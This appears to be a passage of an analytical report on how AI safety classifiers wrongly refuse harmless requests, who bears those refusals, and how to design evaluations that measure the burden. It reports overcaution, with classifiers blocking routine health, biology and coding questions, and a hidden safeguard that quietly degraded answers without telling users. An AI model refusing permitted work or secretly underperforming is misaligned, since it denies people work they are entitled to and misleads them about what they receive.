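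Some of those false refusals were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Whether a block was a mistake therefore depends on the standard:

| Request | Did Anthropic mean to block it at launch? | Would an answer be likely to do harm? |
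|---|---|---|
| Build a working attack on a bank's network | Yes | Yes |
| Find the weaknesses in my own company's software | Yes, because attackers ask this too | Usually not |
| Explain how a cell stores energy | Yes, to be cautious | No |
| "hello!" | No | No |

Under the launch policy, only the block on "hello!" was an error. Judged by likely harm, the block on the biology question and most blocks on the software question were also errors. Anthropic calls blocks in the safety margin "false positives", even though it chose to make them.

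The published average combines all four rows, so it puts an upper bound only on the overall rate of false refusals. If fewer than 5% of sessions had a block, then no more than about 5% of harmless sessions were affected, even if every block was a mistake. But the false refusal rate for harmless biology questions could have been close to 100%.

### How 40 people can bear a 4% rate

If 1,000 users each have 20 sessions and 4% of those sessions contain a block, there are 800 sessions with a block. If the blocks fell at random, about 560 users would have at least one. But if blocks depend on what a person works on, 40 users could have one in every session while the other 960 have none. Those 40 would be in a similar position to the households that a fingerprint reader refuses every month.

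An average over sessions also gives more weight to people who use the model more. Suppose 100 programmers have 100 sessions each and are blocked in 1% of them, while 900 occasional users have two sessions each and are blocked in 20%. In total, 460 of 11,800 sessions are blocked, or 3.9%, so the company can truthfully report a rate below 5% even though the average user's block rate is 18%.

Anthropic published its 95% figure on launch day, so the data must have come from people who had access to the model before the public did. If these were mostly companies testing it on software and office work, they may have asked few of the health questions the public would soon ask. A session is also a coarse unit, because a session with one blocked request counts the same as one with fifty.

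The disease researcher was Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes bug report 66657, which Famulare filed on the GitHub page of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus on the first turn of "essentially every session", including one in which he had typed only "hello!" and the model had read no files.

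Something specific to the account or its settings is more likely to have set off the classifier than the greeting itself, which would have caused the same trouble for everyone who used it. The classifiers process all of the model's input, so hidden text that mentions disease might be enough, but this is a guess. Sending the same greeting from a new account on the same computer would help test this guess.

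Other complaints involve people's occupations. One user reported that Fable 5 would not help edit the résumé of an application security architect. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Like the case collections from India, such reports can show that a failure happens but not how often.

### The same classifiers in six tests

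Tests with a fixed list of questions avoid that problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from several organisations that tested Fable 5 around its launch. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 500 health questions of the kind people type into a search engine. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test with no named author, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard set of academic exams.

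| Who measured | What Fable 5 received | Share blocked or sent to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early users' sessions | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Anonymous test | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% of questions |
| Adiniaev and colleagues | Consumer health questions | 48.6% of questions |
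| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% of questions |

The rates differ so much mainly because the tests contain different amounts of biology, chemistry and security. The tests also use different units, so an 8% rate per task can't be compared directly with a 5% rate per session.

The health questions show most clearly who was wrongly refused. Adiniaev and colleagues found fallback rates of 88.9% for questions about cancer, 79.3% for reproductive health and 68.0% for infectious disease. The rate was 95% for questions containing the word "survive" and 90% for those containing "cancer", which supports Unutmaz's complaint. The questions were harmless by almost any standard, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 90% of the ones that Fable 5 had handed over. Patients with frightening diagnoses and their relatives would have been the most exposed.

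The 48.6% average is less reliable than the pattern. The researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, so questions beginning with words such as "are" and "can" are probably over-represented. This matters because "can you survive" a disease is about prognosis, while "how do I treat" it is about treatment. Questions about prognosis fell back 63.1% of the time and questions about treatment never did, so a random sample of the full list might give a noticeably different average.

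Blocks were similarly concentrated in the exam test. Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The report emphasises that it blocked biology questions more often than virology questions (11 of 15), but with so few questions, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, which is stronger evidence because it shows that the questions themselves were not causing the errors.

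Vals AI reported almost total refusal on cybersecurity questions, which seems to conflict with Fable 5 blocking none of the 15 exam questions on computer security. The classifier may block requests to do something, such as finding a flaw in a program, but not questions about concepts. If so, it would have constantly blocked security professionals but rarely students revising for an exam. With only 15 questions, though, the true block rate for exam questions could be as high as about 20%.

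### What a blocked user loses

A fallback does less harm than a refusal when the weaker model is good enough. Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | Opus answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
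| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

On the science test, then, Fable 5 refused at least 38% of the questions, and Opus answered that many correctly. Someone using Anthropic's app would have lost little on those questions. A scientist using a product whose developer had not turned on the fallback would have got no answer to them. The overall index barely moved, so a buyer who looked only at that score would not have known about the refusals.

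The weaker model is a poorer substitute on harder work. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, and that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. With the safeguards, the model therefore completed about five fewer tasks in every hundred, though some of that gap may be chance variation between runs. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks. It reports only the Mythos score for cybersecurity and for protein design, where Fable's users probably lose most.

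Users can also lose time to a block they don't notice. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log but not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, and few ordinary users would think to do that.

### How the burden moved from June to November

Anthropic changed the classifiers several times after launch, and each change affected different people. The first change followed a June report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company also said that many weaker models could already find the same vulnerabilities. Programmers therefore had more harmless requests blocked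 from July onwards, while the security gain, on Anthropic's own evidence, was small.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had retrained the biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change was meant to help patients, students and clinicians. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

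Suppose that 1,000 biology requests a day fell back before the update, 800 of them elementary or medical questions and 200 from professional research. An 85% cut in the total would leave 150. But if research requests were treated as before, all 200 would still fall back, so either research made up a smaller share of the fallbacks or it benefited too. The later announcement of Fable 5.1 describes the figure differently, as an 85% fall for harmless elementary biology and medical questions. On that definition, 120 of the 800 elementary or medical requests and all 200 research requests would still fall back, a 68% fall in the total. Research would then make up 63% of the fallbacks, up from 20%, with no change in how research requests were treated.

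The fallback rate for the consumer health questions would have fallen from 48.6% to about 7% if the update reduced it by the same 85% as in the traffic Anthropic tested. Running the same 500 questions again would be an easy way to check.

Fable 5.1 brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity. Anthropic's summary reports 60% fewer false positives, but its detailed explanation reports about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them. Security workers benefit either way, but to find out whether the classifier became more accurate, an evaluator has to run the old and new versions on requests that both policies allow.

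The next change may affect everyone outside the vetted organisations. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, argues that the risks of AI depend on choices such as which safeguards a developer uses and how it tests them.

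A pause produces no fallbacks, so classifier statistics will not include the harm it causes. If vetted organisations get new models in the meantime, passing verification will be the only way to get access, and people who can't pass will have to wait, however harmless their work is. The pause could still reduce false refusals in the long run if Anthropic uses the time to build more accurate filters instead of releasing a model with another very broad filter.

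### A restriction that users could not count

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people developing advanced AI models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up competitors whose systems might be as risky as its own but less well protected. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which stated that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or making small adjustments to the model itself.

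Users can count blocks only if they can see them. When a classifier routes a question to Opus and the user gets a notice, they can save it, reword the question or complain. When the restriction is hidden, the user sees only a poor answer, which could equally be an ordinary mistake. A survey wouldn't find these cases, because the people affected don't know about the restriction.

An outsider could in principle detect the restriction by giving the same tasks to Fable 5 and to an unrestricted version. If the unrestricted model solved 60% of a set of chip-design tasks and the restricted one solved 45%, an evaluator would need about 175 tasks on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An engineer could not detect the restriction from one disappointing answer, and almost nobody outside Anthropic had access to an unrestricted version.

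Claburn reported the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These small figures imply a heavy burden on a few organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected, or about 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

The secrecy also harmed people the safeguard may never have been applied to. In the Interconnects article, a developer who builds AI models outside the leading companies wrote that he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field. Anyone doing similar work would have had to spend time checking whether a bad answer was deliberate.

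The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the practice "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Requests flagged by the safeguard now go to Opus with a notice, as other flagged requests do. The change did not make the safeguard more accurate, but AI developers can now collect their blocked requests and show which were harmless.

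Conditions of use can also exclude people without leaving a record. Anthropic required customers to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks and partly to find and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept its private questions. A hospital or law firm with strict rules on confidential data might have had to decline too. Organizations that declined to use the model for this reason would not appear in the sessions from which Anthropic calculated its average. Anthropic later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without having their traffic retained.

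### When a company cannot check who is asking

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

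A nationality check would have reduced these false refusals but distributed the rest unequally, because Americans without a passport at hand would have had to wait or find other documents. Whether an identity check is fair therefore depends partly on what would happen without it, just as the harm from a fingerprint reader depends on how many people went without grain before it was introduced.

### Verification for security workers and biologists

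Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the classifiers for people who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the program first reduced safeguards for vetted defenders on Opus and Sonnet models, with access to Mythos models to follow. Security teams can now also apply for Mythos 5.2.

Applicants need a legitimate defensive purpose. According to Escape, a security company that joined the programme, Anthropic blocks activity that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, even for applicants with a defensive purpose. It also blocks some work with defensive value, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove that it exists, but verified defenders can apply to have that restriction changed. Escape builds tools for this second kind of work and benefits from being known as a verified company,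 so its account is better evidence of the rules than of how well the programme works for other applicants.

The programme suits an established security team. A student, a volunteer maintainer of free software, or an independent bug hunter may do the same work but have no employer to vouch for them. Only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release, so a defender in Kenya could have been refused despite having a good reason to use the model and complete documents.

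Biologists waited longer for access. On 9 June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join an access programme in the coming weeks. On 7 August, it said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research, so most of these researchers went without the model's full abilities for at least eight weeks. By the time of Fable 5.1, the Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants, and life scientists can now apply to it for access to Mythos 5.2.

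Anthropic's separate discount plan for scientists requires the applicant to be a principal investigator, or equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Once verified, that person can add the other researchers in the lab. So a postdoctoral researcher depends on the head of the lab to apply, and a scientist at a small start-up can't qualify. If Anthropic applied the same rule to its biology safeguards, both would face more false refusals than a professor asking the same questions.

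Neither the announcement of Fable 5.1 nor Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 gives the share of applicants accepted, how long decisions take, or the results of any appeals. An acceptance rate would be useful, but it would leave out defenders who read the conditions and did not apply, just as a success rate for one-time passwords leaves out families who never ask for one.

### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

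OpenAI checks both individuals and companies. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals could apply by verifying their identity, and businesses could request access for a whole team. An identity check is easier for a freelance researcher to meet than a requirement for institutional affiliation, but it gives less evidence of what the person intends to do and excludes people who lack an accepted document.

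Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a later addition, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, one of several new schemes that let vetted security companies use OpenAI's models to protect their customers. A small hospital that could not qualify on its own might therefore benefit by hiring one of these companies, but a volunteer project with no budget could not afford to.

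Axios also reports that OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, reproduced 85.6% of known software vulnerabilities in a test, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. This small gap suggests that verified users gain more from being allowed to do the work than from a more capable model. To measure what unverified defenders lose, an evaluator should therefore record how often the ordinary model refuses their tasks, rather than rely on scores from a test that neither model refuses.

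### Guessing a user's age

Age prediction differs from the usual identity check because the company guesses the user's age before the user shows any proof. When OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in January 2026, the system estimated whether an account belonged to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours the person was active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. ChatGPT applies stricter limits on sensitive content to anyone classified as a minor. A misclassified adult could restore full access by taking a selfie for Persona, an outside identity-verification company.

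The selfie takes much less time than applying to a verification programme, but it requires a camera and a willingness to send a picture of one's face to another company. It may also work worst for the adults who need it most. A 19-year-old who keeps a student's hours and asks about homework is easy to mistake for a 17-year-old, both by behaviour and by face.

Suppose ChatGPT has 9,000 adult users, 500 of them aged 18 to 20, and every adult whom it wrongly restricts takes the selfie. With invented error rates, the result might be:

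| | Adult users | Wrongly restricted | Still restricted after the selfie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 | 500 | 200 | 80 |
| Aged 21 and over | 8,500 | 250 | 10 |
| Share aged 18 to 20 | 6% | 44% | 89% |

The selfie helps both groups and removes 80% of the false refusals. But the youngest adults, who are 6% of the total, receive 89% of the false refusals that remain, because the two checks tend to fail for the same people. A document would avoid this problem for people who have one, since a birth date is as clear at 19 as at 50.

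Real error rates are hard to obtain, even for OpenAI, because it doesn't know most users' ages. If a wrongly restricted adult never takes the selfie, the company can't tell that person apart from a correctly identified teenager in its records. Finding these adults would require a sample of users whose ages the evaluator had established independently before the system guessed them.

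## Designing an evaluation of an AI access control that shows who bears the cost

If an AI company replaces a classifier for everyone on the same day, it loses its comparison group, as Jharkhand did when it began reconciliation in every block at once. Evaluators therefore have to do most of their work before the change. Suppose a company is about to replace its biology classifier, and an evaluator wants to know which users the new version will wrongly refuse and what they will lose as a result.

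### 1. Decide who is entitled to pass

The evaluator first chooses one of the two standards described earlier, the company's own policy or the likely harm of an answer. Outside experts then apply that standard to a random sample of blocked requests from each group of users. If the classifier blocked 400 requests from independent biologists in a month, and the experts find that 75 of a random 100 were harmless, the evaluator can estimate 300 false refusals, give or take about 30. The sample should also include requests that the classifier allowed, and the experts should not be told which were blocked, because reviewers who know that a request was blocked may look for reasons to agree with the classifier.

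In *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, the research organisation tairc recommends deciding on the right response to each test request before testing starts. The right response may be a limited answer or a clarifying question, so reviewers need more options than "answer" and "refuse".

Reviewers see only the text, so they can't tell whether a question about a toxin comes from a poisoner or a hospital pharmacist. The evaluator should therefore also recruit a panel of clinicians, biologists and security staff, verify their jobs, and record what they ask during ordinary work, because their purposes are much less in doubt.

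Experts need to see a classifier's decisions as well as its rules, because a classifier can misapply a good rule. Anthropic consulted experts when it rewrote its biology rules, which is useful but doesn't show whether the classifier applies those rules correctly.

### 2. Name the groups in advance

In this example, the evaluator chooses four groups: general users, clinicians, biologists at institutions that qualify for the company's verification programme, and biologists elsewhere. The two groups of biologists ask similar questions, so comparing them shows how much the verification programme helps. Evaluations of other products may need groups based on language or country. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, warns that safety classifiers often over-trigger on content related to marginalized groups, so people who write about those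 groups may need a category too.

An evaluator who chooses groups after seeing the results can nearly always find a gap. Testing many pairs of groups produces false alarms even when the groups are fixed in advance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, adjusts for this across every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might prefer not to report. The same adjustment works for pairs of user groups.

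As in Jharkhand, the evaluation should define groups by facts that predate the change. "Verified users" would be a poor choice, because a stricter classifier pushes more people to apply for verification, which changes who is in the group.

### 3. Follow accounts, not requests

For each account, the evaluator needs to know how many harmless requests the user sent, how many of them the classifier blocked, and when the user was last active. These records distinguish users who are refused repeatedly from those refused only occasionally, and show who has stopped using the model. The evaluator should contact the users who have stopped and keep them in the sample.

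When an AI agent carries out a long job, the evaluator should count wrongly blocked jobs as well as wrongly blocked requests. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design process ends the whole process. If a classifier wrongly blocks each step independently with a 2% probability, a 20-step job has a 33% chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### 4. Work out how many users are needed

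To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many independent requests in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false refusal rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power.

If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.10%, the square bracket is 0.0005 × 0.9995 + 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.0015, and the squared difference is 0.00000025. The formula then gives about 47,000 requests per group. For rates of 3.6% and 11%, close to those of Claude 3 Opus in the biography experiment described earlier, the formula gives about 190.

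These figures assume that every request comes from a different person. Requests from one person tend to share a fate, so the evaluator has to multiply n by the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one user's requests, which a pilot study can estimate. With 50 requests per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8.

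| Rates to tell apart | Independent requests per group | Requests per group at 50 per user | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% and 0.10% | 47,000 | 508,000 | 10,200 |
| 3.6% and 11% | 190 | 2,050 | 41 |

Logging more requests per user hardly reduces the number of users needed. The first comparison needs at least 9,400 users per group (47,000 × 0.2), however many requests each user sends. The 41 users in the second row are too few for the formula to be reliable, so a careful evaluator would recruit perhaps twice as many.

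The design effect is larger when some users send far more requests than others. Suppose 90 users send 10 requests each and ten users send 410 each. The average is still 50, but m should now be the sum of the squared counts divided by the total number of requests, which is 338. The design effect rises from 10.8 to about 68. Capping the number of requests analyzed per user lowers it again.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied public chat logs to find out how people react when a model refuses them. In one set of 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, allowing for repeat users multiplied the standard error by 6.55. The design effect was therefore about 43 (6.55²), so the conversations provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the repetition would have reported a significant effect that the data did not support.

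Few companies have 10,200 virologists among their users, so for small groups like this the evaluator should test harmless requests close to the restricted subject, where refusal rates are higher and a small sample can reveal a large gap. Testing whether a new classifier changes the gap between two groups takes more data, because the evaluator has to compare both groups under both versions. Each of the four combinations of group and version needs about twice the n in the formula to detect a change of the same size.

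### 5. Randomize accounts when the classifier changes

The company can give the new version to a random half of the accounts in each group and leave the other half on the old version for a month. Exam seasons, news and product updates change what people ask, which could distort a before-and-after comparison, but here they affect both halves alike.

The evaluation should randomize business customers as whole organisations. Otherwise a biologist on the old version can pass a blocked question to a colleague on the new one, and the measured difference will shrink.

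Randomizing each request separately would be a serious mistake because a blocked user could resend the same request until it reached the looser version. With even odds each time, five attempts would give a 97% chance of reaching it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise a similar concern about experiments on social media, where malicious actors could exploit the randomization and unmoderated posts could harm other people. Including only accounts that existed before the company announced the experiment makes it harder for attackers to open dozens of accounts and use the most permissive one.

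The same researchers estimated the effect of deleting comments without randomizing. Facebook scored comments for violence and incitement and deleted most of those above a threshold. In a dataset of 412 million comments, the researchers compared those just above the threshold with those just below it, which were nearly alike. People whose comments Facebook deleted posted less at first but gradually returned to their old rate, so a one-week follow-up would have exaggerated the lasting effect.

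An AI company could use its classifier's scores in the same way, but it would learn only about borderline requests. If a biologist's questions all score far above the threshold, the company has no similar questions just below it to compare them with, and the classifier may harm this biologist most.

Companies have published little from live tests of this kind. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk-control model that ran for several months on an online platform. The model released wrongly flagged cases equal to about 20% of an older model's false positives. The paper withholds traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons, so readers can't tell how precise the 20% figure is. Publishing thresholds could help attackers, but confidence intervals for each group's false refusal rate would reveal much less.

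### 6. Where a mistake could be dangerous, test without acting on the verdict

If the new version might miss dangerous requests, the company can run it on real traffic while the old version still makes the decisions, which engineers call a *shadow deployment*. Both versions process the same requests, so the experts can concentrate on those where the decisions differ. A shadow deployment shows whom the new version would refuse, but not what those people would do after being refused.

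Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a classifier on traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for a version published a year earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a still earlier prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is a large improvement, although some of it may reflect differences in traffic, since nobody ran both versions on the same requests. The 0.05% also includes correct blocks, and it is an average across all users, so the rate among biologists could be much higher.

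Some evidence suggests that classifiers with the same average refusal rate can differ in which harmless requests they refuse. When Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the type that needed the least compute flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did.

Sending requests that are known to be harmless is safer still. The anonymous exam test of Fable 5 published by seconds0 did this, but it used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, which would have been better. Test accounts also have no history, so testing with them will miss account-specific problems like the one Famulare seems to have had.

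In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains that Stripe can't observe whether a payment it blocked would have turned out to be fraudulent, and suggests randomly allowing a small share of the payments it would otherwise block. If Stripe let through 100 of 10,000 such payments at random and 30 proved honest, about 3,000 of the 10,000 were probably honest. This would cause a few more refunds and disputes. Letting through a random 1% of blocked requests about dangerous pathogens could do far more harm, so AI companies should not use this method for their most serious risks.

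### 7. Ask users what happened next

An independent survey team should contact a random sample of wrongly refused users within a few days of the refusal. It should ask whether they finished the task, rephrased the question, switched to another tool or gave up, and how much time they lost. It should also survey similar users who were not refused, since people abandon tasks for other reasons.

Logs are a poor measure of how a refusal affects users because sending another message can mean opposite things. Since a model may refuse a prompt one day and answer a nearly identical one the next, Kireyev could compare people who had asked for much the same thing. In seven of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

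In one of those six, people seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, but in 78% of their written follow-ups they retried or escalated the refused request. A company that measured engagement by the number of messages would have counted these frustrated follow-ups as a success.

Kireyev's estimates cover correct refusals as well as false ones. Like the threshold comparison, the method can be hardest to apply to the strictest gatekeepers when only logs are available. One model refused 68% of the risky prompts, often so predictably that few similar prompts had received an answer.

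The form of a refusal also affects how much it burdens the user. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to various requests. Giving general information without the risky details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A polite partial answer may still leave the work undone, so the survey should cover whether the task got done as well as the user's opinion of the reply.

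### 8. Measure missed harmful requests in the same groups

A classifier may refuse one group less often because it is worse at recognising harmful requests from that group. Real attacks are too rare to test for this, so specialists should send equal numbers of harmful test requests from accounts that resemble each group, and the company should intercept any answers.

The evaluator should then weight the misses by severity. Anthropic has proposed scoring each way of bypassing its safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The proposal has no matching scale for false refusals. An evaluator could build one based on how important the blocked task was, how long the delay lasted, and whether another tool could have done the work.

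### An invented evaluation

Suppose the company randomizes 20,000 accounts, and each sends 50 harmless health or biology requests in a month. Refused users get an answer from a weaker model. Biologists at qualifying institutions can also apply for an exemption that loosens the classifier. The 10,000 accounts on the new version have these results:

| | General users | Clinicians | Biologists, qualifying institution | Biologists, elsewhere | All |
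|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 10,000 |
| False refusals | 450 | 150 | 600 | 300 | 1,500 |
| False refusal rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Users refused on three or more days | 0.2% | 2% | 30% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Share of accounts | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 100% |
| Burden share | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Time lost per false refusal | 5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 120 min | 39 min |
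| Backup route succeeded | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 71% |
| Tasks left unfinished | 45 | 30 | 120 | 240 | 435 |
| Harmful test requests missed | 2% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Biologists outside qualifying institutions hold 1% of the accounts but have 55% of the unfinished tasks, and each loses an average of six hours a month. The company could still announce a false refusal rate of 0.3%.

The difference between the two groups of biologists' false refusal rates, 4% and 6%, may be due to chance. With a design effect of 10.8, the 5,000 requests from the smaller group provide only as much information as about 460 independent requests, and the margin of error on its 6% rate is about two percentage points either way. The gap in the backup route, 80% against 20%, is much too large to explain by chance. The evaluator should therefore tell the company to work on the backup route first.

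If the exemption route worked as well for biologists elsewhere as it does for those at qualifying institutions, 180 of the 435 unfinished tasks would get done without any change to the classifier. But the last row shows that the classifier misses three times as many harmful test requests from the group that can get exemptions, so extending exemptions to more people would probably let more harmful requests through. The company could look for a stricter way to vet independent biologists or accept the extra risk, but with these figures in the table, it would have to make that choice openly.

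The evaluation should include the same table for accounts still on the old version. If those accounts had 2,500 false refusals, including 300 among biologists elsewhere, the new version cut total false refusals by 40% without reducing them for that group.

### Where the comparison with ration shops breaks down

An evaluator of an AI access control should publish a range for the false refusal rate, not a single figure. A ration shop has a list of people entitled to grain, but an AI company has to infer what a stranger intends to do with an answer, and experts may disagree. If reviewers agree that 60 of 100 blocked requests were harmless and disagree about another 15, then 60% to 75% of the refusals were false. The evaluator can still start with entitled people rather than the gate's log, using a recruited panel in place of the ration list.

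AI users can also rephrase a question or try a competitor, while a family in Jharkhand usually had only one ration shop. The typical false refusal therefore does much less harm in AI, and multiplying the number of blocks by a fixed amount of harm would overstate the total. But while rephrasing helps when an unlucky word set off the classifier, it does little for a virologist whose whole subject is restricted, and competitors may restrict the same subject. People who switch also disappear from the company's data, just as discouraged families disappeared from the shops' logs.

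Attackers adapt to AI safeguards, sometimes within days, much as some welfare dealers in Jharkhand learned to take fingerprints without handing over grain. But the AI company also updates its safeguards in response, and each update can create new false refusals. After Fable 5's launch, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls any score measured with the classifiers on "a moving target". The Jharkhand experiment could describe one rollout for years, but a measured rate for an AI classifier may be out of date in a month. An evaluator should therefore record the classifier's version and the test dates, and repeat the harmless test requests after every update.

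Finally, welfare researchers can visit a household and see who lives there, while AI companies often know little about their users. Guessing a user's group from past questions makes the results less accurate. If the false refusal rate is actually 6% for biologists and 0.1% for others, but a fifth of the accounts labelled as biologists belong to someone else, the measured rate for biologists will be about 4.8%.

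Asking every user about their job, health or ethnicity would give better labels, but it would also create a sensitive database that most users have no reason to want. Recruiting a panel of volunteers avoids much of this problem. An outside survey team can hold the volunteers' personal details while the company holds their refusal records under code numbers. An independent analyst can then join the two and publish only group totals. Volunteers may be more patient or more skilled than other users, so the evaluator should compare how often the classifier blocks them with how often it blocks similar accounts outside the panel. For many questions, the evaluator needs to collect only occupation and language.
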